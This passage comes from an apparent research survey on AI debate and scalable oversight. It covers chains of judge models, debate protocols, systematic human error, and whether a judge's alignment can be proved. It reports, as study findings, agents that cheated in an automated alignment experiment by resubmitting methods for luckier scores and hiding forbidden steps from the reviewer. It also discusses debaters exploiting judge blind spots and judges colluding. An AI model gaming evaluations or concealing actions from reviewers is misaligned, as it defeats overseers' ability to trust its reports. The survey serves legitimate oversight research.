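Engels and colleagues' estimates for the actual games are discouraging. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the villagers' game, 10.0% with hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in the escape simulation. Debate has by far the highest rate, but a judge choosing at random would pick the right side half the time. They also expect the rates to fall further as the systems get stronger.

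These figures come from models from 2025 or earlier, which were prompted to deceive but not trained to. The experiments measured only single steps. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps are independent, and they acknowledge that real dependencies "could compound or attenuate errors". Compounding would mean *a* > 1 and attenuation *a* < 1, so their results can't show whether Thiessen or Shah is right. The calculation also treats every model that loses to its overseer as fit to oversee the next one, but a judge may pick the true answer in a debate without making the debaters any more trustworthy.

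Developers can partly choose how large the step in capability is from one model to the next. The Google DeepMind paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump far ahead when inputs such as computing power increase gradually. The blog post *On Google's Safety Plan* includes an objection that this isn't certain enough to assume in a safety case, and that progress from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already somewhat discontinuous. A reply from the Google side says that those jumps fit well within its definition of continuity and that the approach should handle larger ones. Continuity in this sense doesn't ensure that a judge is close in ability to its successor. The same reply suggests that a release that looks like a leap to users may look continuous to the developer. A developer could save versions from partway through training and use them as intermediate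 judges, though this would make the chain longer.

### Can one model correct another?

An experiment in which one model reduces another's misalignment would provide more direct evidence. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes close. Its models design the training as well as carry it out, which goes beyond bootstrapping. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah objects to describing such automated research as Google DeepMind's plan. The paper's results still bear on his claim that capable models can help find and correct failures.

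Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures, one at a time, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For up to 48 hours, an agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five tests. It wasn't allowed to use its own answers as training data, so any gain had to come from the method. For all ten failures, models trained with the best methods outperformed the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

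The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one it closed. A method that closes half the gap leaves half of the failures in place, which looks like a = 0.5. But this compares a model with its own earlier state and doesn't show which errors it inherited from the model that trained it. The usual targets were also small models of two to seven billion parameters, far weaker than Opus 4.8, so a strong model was correcting weak ones, which is the reverse of bootstrapping.

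In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after only about 2,400 training examples the result approached the alignment scores of the released Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had trained with its own process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 ranks it below the company's Opus-class models in capability. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures they had set out to reduce, and they caution that the finding doesn't extend to alignment in general.

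The researchers also caught the trusted models cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer, which also ran on Opus 4.8. The researchers excluded these runs but may have missed others. A rate of 2.4% is low for a research assistant but high for a judge, because debaters look for the cases in which the judge goes wrong.

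Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can measure, which they contrast with problems such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to check. Their results support Shah's argument in cases where somebody already knows what a failure looks like. A judge's hidden bias, or its leniency toward a system it favours, belongs with the hard-to-check problems, which they did not study.

### Is any generation already aligned?

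Developers' own assessments in 2026 are favourable but do not claim full alignment. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 finds no dangerous coherent misaligned goals but does find "limited context-dependent misalignment". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and says the company had judged another of its models, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk.

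Anthropic rated the risk from Sonnet 5 as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar verdict that the risk from that model was very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. His *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5. Thezvi attributes this to alignment techniques improving while capabilities improve faster. He adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the underlying risk isn't growing.

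Risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how often it goes wrong, so the rise in assessed risk doesn't establish that errors are accumulating from one generation to the next. If two generations each misbehave in one case in a thousand but the second can do ten times the damage, the risk has risen while the error rate has stayed the same. A model can also pose a very low risk of catastrophe and still make too many errors to be a reliable judge, since most wrong verdicts on leaf questions harm nobody directly.

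Thiessen is therefore right that nobody has shown a current model to be fully aligned, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have done so. Bootstrapping can still work without such a model, but it needs a first judge that makes few enough errors and a process that doesn't multiply them. The published assessments give some support for the first condition and much less for the second.

### Is the argument circular?

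On this argument, generation 5 is trustworthy because generation 4 judged its training, and generation 4 is trustworthy because generation 3 judged its own. The chain ends at an early model that was weak enough for people to check its work themselves, or too weak to deceive them, so the argument isn't circular. Like a proof by induction, it needs a starting case and a reason why each case leads to the next. The starting case is fairly secure. Most of the doubt concerns the step from one generation to the next, which a long chain repeats many times.

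The argument does become circular when models of the same kind supply the evidence for that step. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's alignment tests. The evaluators come largely from the same model family as the system under test, so their agreement with it may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the verdicts on Opus 4.8 are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 likewise rests partly on its experience with earlier models, which is sound evidence to the extent that the company understood those models correctly.

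Suppose a new model gives wrong verdicts in 4% of debates, and an evaluator from the same family makes three quarters of the same mistakes itself. The evaluator will detect errors in only 1% of debates. If the previous generation's true error rate was 2%, the developer will believe the rate has halved, when it has in fact doubled. An evaluator that shared a quarter of the mistakes would detect errors in 3% of debates, and the developer would see that the error rate had risen.

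A developer can answer the charge of circularity with evidence from outside the chain of models. Chen and colleagues did this by keeping one set of tests where their agents couldn't access it. Mathematics or programming questions with known answers serve the same purpose. A judge from another company might too, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. For questions without known answers, people have to provide the outside evidence, and its quality depends on how many verdicts they can check and which ones they choose.

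## The case for keeping humans as judges and asking them less

If judging debates took little enough human effort, a developer could keep people as judges and wouldn't have to prove a model aligned or rely on its predecessor. Much of the theoretical work on debate since 2018 has aimed to reduce that effort by changing the rules, so that a person answers one or a few narrow questions and never has to weigh the whole exchange.

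### Human judgement as a black box

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses a weakness in the 2018 theory, which is that an honest debater could need exponentially many steps to defend a true answer, more than any real system could perform. The newer theory requires the honest debater to run in polynomial time and still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly" efficient because the judge also has to do far less work than either debater.

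The theory models human judgement as an oracle that takes a question and returns yes or no. The debaters and the judge can question the oracle, but none of them can see how it reaches an answer. The task is a set of instructions, and some of the steps consult the oracle. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with a clear methodological flaw, and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so that step consults the oracle.

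When a debater consults the oracle in training, the debater predicts what people would say from what it has already learned. A human rater answers only when the judge consults the oracle, so the amount of human work in training depends only on how often the judge does so.

In the main protocol, debater A writes out every step of a T-step task, along with each step's result. Debater B names one step that it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and consults a person if the step needs human judgement. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, and an honest B can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, any step B names will pass. The honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the number of questions to people stays constant as T grows.

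This protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater questions copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Lying consistently is harder when the copies' answers have to agree. With language models, a developer can get the same effect simply by deleting the earlier messages before asking the question. The judge can also look up single lines of the transcript without reading the rest. A slower protocol works without cross-examination. Debater A states where the computation stood at its halfway point, debater B chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left.

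People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so another version of the theorem treats the oracle's answers as random. A might estimate that three quarters of raters would call a study flawed. If B objects, raters vote, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long task, so the theorem assumes a limit on their effect. If the chance of a yes to any single question shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a final yes must shift by less than K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K².

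A constant number of questions can still be large. With K equal to 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. This figure comes from constants in a proof, and a tighter analysis might reduce it a lot. When people's answers are fixed and certain, a few answers are enough.

### Why the theory needs two debaters

Long before debate was proposed, complexity theorists proved that a single untrusted system can convince a weak verifier of the result of any PSPACE computation. This method can't replace the opponent in a debate that relies on human judgement, because the verifier needs the program's code. The verifier turns the program into algebra, so that "x and y" becomes x × y, and tests the formula on numbers such as 3 and 5 that the program never handles. A false claim that would be hard to spot among zeros and ones then fails at almost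 every number the verifier could try. Human judgement can't be tested this way, because a person can say whether a study is flawed but not what the verdict would be on an input halfway between two studies.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when everyone involved has access to the same black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the single-prover theorem becomes false for some black boxes, so it does not relativise. The theorem that debate can solve PSPACE problems does, which is the main theoretical reason for having two debaters when the feedback comes from people. A protocol's theorem has to relativise before anyone relies on the protocol with human judges, but this doesn't mean that the judges are right. It also gives little information about the limits of the AI systems, since the usual model gives the debaters the same access to human judgement as the verifier.

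*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to do without the second debater even when the computation consults an oracle. It argues that debate assumes equally able debaters, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says this alternative works if the result would hold even with a small fraction of the oracle's answers corrupted, or if the oracle has a simple algebraic structure. Human judgement is unlikely to have that structure, but some questions may well meet the first condition.

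### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge must inspect. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect so that the honest debater can force the right verdict. The bits can come from the input or the transcript, and the transcript can be any length.

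If f depends on all n bits of its input, then DQC(f) is at least log n, with logarithms to base 2. Across all possible runs, a judge that reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can look in fewer than 2^ℓ places. Its verdict can't depend on a bit anywhere else, so 2^ℓ must exceed n. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

The upper bound comes from cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes f. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and B gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log s bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. Therefore

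DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3.

The judge needs to read about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates, and about 43 for one with a trillion. More generally, the functions that a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those that debate can decide efficiently at all. Finding a function that needs much more may be very hard. A proof that some problem with easily checked solutions requires log n + 6 bits would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound known for any such problem is about 5n.

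Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is their lower bound, and the number the judge needs can rise slowly with the size of the computation. The figure also counts bits read, not human judgements. Of the 23 bits in the million-gate example, 20 only tell the judge where to look, and three let it check one logic gate. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves open how questions about human values would fit in.

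### Flaws that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to expand only the disputed part, as they did with the supply contract.

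After running many debates between people, Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this approach in *Debate update* (2020), which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a question into parts so that one part must be false, but neither side can tell which.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Let x be the product of two enormous primes, and let A claim that x is itself prime. A divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether x is prime, so B knows that one of the ten statements is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factor, and finding it would mean solving the problem that RSA encryption relies on for its security, so B can only guess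 which interval contains it. If A divides each chosen interval into ten again, the chance that B guesses right ten times in a row is one in ten billion.

The debate nearly always ends at a number that isn't a factor of x, so even a perfect judge would correctly rule for A. The failure comes from the limits of the debaters, and it would remain if the developer replaced a doubtful judge model with a careful person or a model proved aligned.

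### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, B doesn't need to find the flaw. Debater A, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and debater B, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of answers to them. A then chooses a subclaim to pursue and predicts whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. In the next round, A divides that subclaim further and earns a reward if B's new estimates differ from the old one in the direction A predicted. In the last round, the judge compares B's probability with a human answer. The rewards grow each round so B can't gain by misstating its estimates early and correcting them later.

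In the example with prime numbers, B can say that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each has a 10% chance of containing it. B is then certain that x is not prime without knowing where the factor is. A has to show that one of the 10% estimates is wrong, but doesn't know where the factor is either. A will most likely pick an interval with no factor, where B was off by only ten percentage points. If A repeats the trick in the next round, B is off by only one point, so A gains very little from obfuscation.

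B can use low probabilities to defeat true arguments as well, unless the arguments can tolerate some doubt about their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this tolerance ρ-stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if changing the correct answers to its subclaims, each with probability at most ε and in any combination, changes the overall conclusion with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Reversing 17 of them at random would overturn it every time, but each of the 66 would have only about a one in four chance of being reversed, so ρ is about 4. If the conclusion needed all 99 studies to be right, reversing one at random would be enough, and ρ would be 99. Mathematical proofs are often like this, because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen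 and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical subclaims while debate handles the less exact ones.

Only the guarantee for honest provers depends on stability. If A's argument is unstable or obfuscated, B can still keep A's reward low, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting true claims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The three researchers who found and fixed the error co-wrote the July 2026 revision.

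The theorem also requires B to have more computing power than A, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. UK AISI lists a protocol with tighter limits on computing power among its open problems. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which B has adapted to A's strategy.

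Li and colleagues remove the last two limits with simpler rules. A divides its claim into subclaims and answers each one. B can object that the result is too sensitive to errors, and A loses if the objection is correct. If B doesn't object, it picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument. If A says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim and is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so B has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If A says that 50 of 99 support it, a single error could reverse the conclusion, so A loses if B objects. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does.

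A liar still escapes most of the time. Over d rounds, B catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is one debate in 1,024 when ρ is 4 and there are five rounds. At that rate, catching a liar with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 debates, each ending in one question to a person. That is far fewer than the 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final questions in the full tree. But Li and colleagues also prove that a judge needs on the order of ρ^d human answers for such an argument under any rules that treat human judgement as a black box, so better rules of this type can't reduce the number to a handful.

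### What the theorems assume about the judge

| Protocol | What the judge has to do | What counts as a correct answer | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | put a constant number of questions to people | whatever people answer, or the share who say yes | A must write out every step |
| *Debate is efficient with your time* | read log s + 3 bits | the output of a known function | debaters have unlimited computing power |
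| Prover-estimator debate | compare one estimate with a human answer | whatever people answer | the argument is stable, and B has more computing power than A |
| Li and colleagues | put one question to people per debate, in about ρ^d debates | whatever people answer | the argument is stable |

In the three protocols that consult people, their answers are correct by definition. A developer could put a judge model in place of the human oracle, and the proofs would still hold. Debate would then find the answer implied by the model's judgements, as it does with the program H in the 2018 theory. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer human judges over models, so the case for human judges has to rest on evidence about people.

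*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that human judgement is fallible and that the oracle will probably be flawed in practice. It raises, but doesn't answer, the question of whether debate could still work if the oracle erred on a small set of questions, or on a random selection of them.

Asking fewer questions makes each answer matter more. In cross-examination, a mistaken ruling on a single step decides the whole debate. Li and colleagues' protocol is even more vulnerable to mistakes, because honest and dishonest debaters can lose at nearly the same rate. In the five-round example, if people judge perfectly, an honest A never loses and a dishonest A may lose only one debate in 1,024. If people instead answer a random 1% of the final questions wrongly, the honest debater loses 1.0% of its debates and the dishonest one about 1.1%. The developer would need tens of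 thousands of debates to tell them apart.

Besides judging the final questions well, people have to judge whether the answers to the subclaims settle the main claim. A majority of 99 studies is good evidence if the studies are independent, but much weaker if 60 of them used the same faulty data. Stability doesn't address this problem, because it assumes the majority rule is correct. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a study of handing alignment research to AI agents, argues that debate and similar methods may fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

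### A million debates, one question each

Narrow questions are quicker to answer, but a training run contains a great many of them. If a person needed one minute to judge a debate instead of ten, judging a million debates would take about eight working years rather than 83, which a large company could manage. The total rises again if each question needs several raters, or if the signal is so faint that training takes many more debates.

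Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras intend people to judge only during training. During deployment, A and B still debate, and the user trusts A's answer unless B points out a flaw. This saves human time but gives up the continued training that the safety case relies on to keep the error rate from drifting. A developer that wants to keep training during deployment also needs a judge for those debates.

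The usual solution is to train a model to predict people's answers, which reintroduces a judge model. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by referring to "(simulated) human inputs". The protocols still make the model's job easier, because it has to predict answers to short questions rather than assess long arguments. This reduces how much the developer has to trust the model, but removes the need for trust only where people can answer every question.

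### When people share the same errors

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that shared human biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. Training makes the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Keeping people as judges removes the risk of a judge model with aims of its own, but the debaters can still learn what people tend to get wrong.

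Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule to limit the effect of human errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some known distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. Debater A defends a claim and B attacks it. B may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution and replace the human answer to any of them with any answer it likes. Irving calls this "Bob rejection" because the second debater is customarily named Bob. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

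Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.5%, so B can rewrite five answers. A's case depends on most of nine studies being sound, and people would judge all nine sound. B reverses five of those judgments, and A loses. With eleven studies, B can still reverse only five, and A wins by six to five. A therefore has an incentive to find arguments with more evidence than they need, much as it does under the stability condition.

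The rule depends heavily on which distribution of questions the developer uses. It could be the questions people normally encounter, or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge, which the developer can always observe by running the debaters. Irving warns that these could be very different, in which case a low error rate on ordinary questions would offer no protection.

B also needs a practical way to mark its questions, because a complete list would be far too long. Irving suggests freezing a copy of B, which he names Cliff, before the debate starts. For each question, the developer asks Cliff whether to reject the human answer, then resets it so that it can't adapt. The developer can check that Cliff doesn't reject too many human answers by testing it on questions drawn from the distribution. However, Cliff has to work out in advance which answers will matter, and Irving doesn't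 yet know how to let it do this gradually during the debate.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. One reply suggested paying larger teams of experts for better answers, to estimate roughly how often ordinary judges are wrong. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. That would set ε by what the developer can tolerate, and the reply concedes that this "isn't amazing". Another worry was that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny share of all possible questions. B could then change every relevant answer without exceeding its limit, and A would lose even when it was right.

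UK AISI still describes systematic human error as a major problem for debate, and asks whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias. A solution would also help developers who use model judges. Irving's rule limits how many answers can be wrong, whatever the cause, so in principle it covers a judge model's blind spots and even deliberate lies. The developer would still have to show that the model's wrong answers stay below ε on the questions that trained debaters choose.

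## Can a judge model's alignment be proved?

Whether a developer could prove such a limit on a judge model's errors depends on what counts as a proof. People use the word for four things that justify very different decisions: a theorem about the judge's weights, a theorem about debate that assumes a good judge, a statistical bound from tests, and, more loosely, a safety case.

### Four things a proof could show

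Let x be the transcript of a debate, J(x) the judge model's verdict on it, and H\*(x) the verdict that the judge's human principals would endorse on reflection. If D is a distribution of transcripts, the judge's average error on D is

err(J, D) = Pr[J(x) ≠ H\*(x)], with x drawn from D.

A worst-case guarantee means that J(x) = H\*(x) for every x in X, the set of all possible transcripts. If the judge's verdicts are partly random, the guarantee can instead be that the judge errs with probability at most s on every x.

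| Meaning of "proved" | Claim | What it would license |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem about the judge's weights | J(x) = H\*(x) for every x in X, or the weaker err(J, D) ≤ ε | training any debaters on J, or, for the weaker claim, using J on transcripts from D |
| Theorem about debate | if J(x) = H\*(x) for every x in X, optimal play gives the right answer | trusting the protocol once somebody has established the premise |
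| Statistical bound | with 95% confidence, err(J, D) ≤ ε | using J on transcripts from D, with a known risk that the tests were lucky |
| Safety case | in setting C, the probability of an unacceptable outcome is at most r | using the whole system in C while the assumptions hold |

The theorems about protocols such as prover-estimator debate belong in the second row. Their proofs assume that the judge is accurate, so they provide no evidence that it is.

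The difference between average and worst-case error matters because debaters choose what the judge reads. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies people checking a model's answers, examines whether earlier guarantees limit false acceptance for every strategy or only the average error over a set of tasks. It also points out that classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas a person may make mistakes. A judge model may also make mistakes.

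None of the four claims is about the judge's goals. Those goals still matter for an average bound, because they affect the judge's verdicts on transcripts outside D, whereas a worst-case theorem would cover every transcript.

### No formula for the right verdict

To prove that J matches H\*, someone has to write down H\*. This takes a few lines of code when the question is whether 91 is prime, but nobody knows how to write down H\* when the question is whether a caffeine study has a clear methodological flaw.

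*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so a formal definition of harmful advice would need a detailed model of the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A definition of the verdict that people "would endorse on reflection" has all of these problems, and it also refers to reflection that never takes place.

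Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, meaning one that encodes everything people might want in every context. At level 2, the developer writes the specification in ordinary language and a black-box AI system interprets it. A judge model told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing fits this level. Proving the judge correct would require a better specification, but developers use such a judge because they don't have one.

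Developers can substitute H, the verdicts people actually give, which they can collect. But then the judge could do well either by working out which debater is right or by predicting what a person would say. Suppose people get 2% of leaf questions wrong in a consistent way, perhaps because they misread double negatives in contracts, and a developer trains a judge to match their verdicts. A judge that predicted people perfectly would match every label, while a perfectly honest one would match 98%. Training would therefore favour the predictor, and a theorem that the judge's verdict J(x) equals H(x) for every question x would certify it even though it repeats people's mistakes.

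Better labels reduce the difference between judging honestly and predicting what a person would say, but they don't eliminate it. If the developer corrects the labels on questions with double negatives, an honest judge and a model that predicts what a *careful* person would say will give the same answers to those questions, but may still differ on others. Looking inside the model might not show which of the two it is either. A predictor needs a detailed model of people, but an honest judge may need one too, at least for questions about what people value.

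Debate was meant to stop AI systems from telling people what they will accept instead of the truth. A similar problem arises for the judge, which could predict people's answers instead of giving correct ones. But the judge's questions are smaller, so people should make fewer mistakes on them, and where they make very few, a judge that predicts their answers is good enough. Buhl and colleagues can therefore accept a judge that simulates people, as long as a separate argument shows that people have little systematic error.

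### What clean tests establish

Testing avoids the need for a formula, because it only takes correct verdicts on a sample. Suppose the judge's true error rate on D is ε and the developer tests it on n transcripts drawn independently from D. The chance that it makes no mistakes is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn),

which falls to 5% when εn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean tests give a limit of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The rate of 0.001% that the judge needed for 1,024 leaf questions takes 300,000. If the judge failed once, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, and the developer would need around 470,000 tests with no further failure.

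If a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the rate is probably below one per million, but a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of completing the million miles without intervention.

Testing a judge at these rates requires correct verdicts to compare with its own, and those are hard to get. If the people checking the judge made a mistake once in a thousand verdicts, a perfect judge would appear to fail 300 times in 300,000. Someone would have to settle each disagreement, and mistakes that the judge shared with the checkers would never appear as disagreements.

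A bigger limitation is that the result applies only to D. If training the debaters makes no kind of transcript more than c times as common as it was in D, the judge's error rate on the new transcripts is at most c·ε. But c could be large. Citations of invented industry standards, which appeared in one in a thousand debates in D, could become up to 1,000 times as common. A tested error rate of 0.001% would then guarantee only that the rate on the new transcripts is at most 1%. If debaters discover a kind of argument that never occurred in D, no value of c is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

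The developer could test on transcripts from trained debaters, but further training would change the distribution of transcripts again. Dalrymple and colleagues give the similar example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. They add that it is difficult to rule out through testing that a system recognises the test environment and behaves differently there.

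### Proofs from the weights

A proof based on the judge's weights could cover transcripts that nobody had sampled. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what such a proof involves for very small models. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. They aimed to prove that a model's average accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) was at least some bound b.

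One proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. A model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. A proof that used the model's division into separate parts needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that used more of the explanation needed about two million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

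The models were equally good in each case. The guarantees fell because the explanation did not account for small irregularities in the weights, and a valid proof has to allow for the most harmful way these could combine. Gross and colleagues call this the key challenge for the approach. Guessing between two debaters would be right 50% of the time, so a guarantee of 70% is weak, and 95.3% is still far below the 99.999% in the leaf-question example.

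*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program V(θ, E) that takes a model's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a lower bound on the model's performance. A bad explanation makes the bound low but not false, so nobody has to trust the explanation, which could even come from an untrusted AI system.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers of a model with one shared set of features. The description is inexact, so the proof carries an error bound from each layer to the next:

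ε(l) ≤ K(l)·ε(l−1) + t(l).

K(l) limits how much layer l can magnify an incoming error, and t(l) is the new error at that layer. If every layer could double the incoming error and added 0.01 of its own, the bound would be about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty. In the paper's main experiments, on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative for some single layers but meaningless for the whole model. The paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models". A judge with eight billion parameters would be about 240 times the size of the story-writing model and nearly a million times the size of the models that Gross and colleagues have complete proofs for.

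The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, is pursuing heuristic explanations, which are less demanding than proofs. A heuristic explanation estimates how a model behaves from its structure, presuming that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each shift a result by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, but if the directions are unrelated, the total will typically be around 0.1. Buhl and colleagues list formal heuristic explanations among several early ideas for obtaining the exploration guarantee that their safety case needs. The presumption suits a judge's accidental errors better than deliberate ones, since a colluding judge's errors would be related by design.

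Others prove narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about a transformer's attention, such as which items receive the most, for every input within a bounded distance of one example. In the contract debate, such a proof might show that the judge keeps attending to the last sentence of clause 7 under any small change to the input. It wouldn't show that the judge reads the sentence correctly, and it would no longer apply once a debater wrote a substantially different argument.

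### Proving each answer

A model could also prove its answers one at a time, which would remove the need for a theorem about its weights. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove to a verification program V that the answer is right. V must be sound, meaning that it accepts any wrong answer to any question with probability at most s, whatever system defends the answer. This must hold even if that system has V's code and unlimited computing power. If V accepts the model's answers on a share β of the questions in some distribution, the model must be right on at least a share β − s of all questions in that distribution.

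Researchers have tried this on a small scale with a transformer that computes greatest common divisors. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. One proof is that 53 divides both numbers and 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. Checking this proof takes a little arithmetic and doesn't require knowing how the model found the answer.

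The guarantee requires someone to write V for a precisely defined function and prove that V is sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models and related work rely on such hand-written verifiers, not learned ones. This limits their use for judges. If a developer has a sound V for some kind of leaf question, the debaters can submit their proofs directly to V, and the developer doesn't need a judge model. It needs one only for questions where it has no sound V.

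*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows how to learn a verifier from a set of correct proofs, under the strong assumption that a finite list of candidate verifiers includes a perfect one. The algorithm discards every candidate that disagrees with the examples, then accepts a new proof only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect candidate is never discarded and rejects every faulty proof, so the learned verifier never accepts a faulty one.

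In return, it will reject many correct proofs until it has seen enough examples, and the paper's bound on the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers. Forty on-off settings give about a trillion candidates, and a neural network gives vastly more. The developer also has to know that one of the candidates is a perfect verifier. This may be easy to establish for arithmetic, but for judgements about research it means assuming most of what the developer wanted to prove.

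### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader programme called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. They expect AI systems to do much of the work of finding proofs. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the system that found it.

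Easier proofs would help with a judge's size but would not supply H\*. For concepts that are hard to define, Dalrymple and colleagues consider writing the specification in formal logic and leaving some terms to neural networks. In the contract debate, the logical part could specify that B wins if the last sentence of clause 7 exempts adjustments for inflation. A network would still have to determine whether the sentence exempts them, which is the same leaf question as before.

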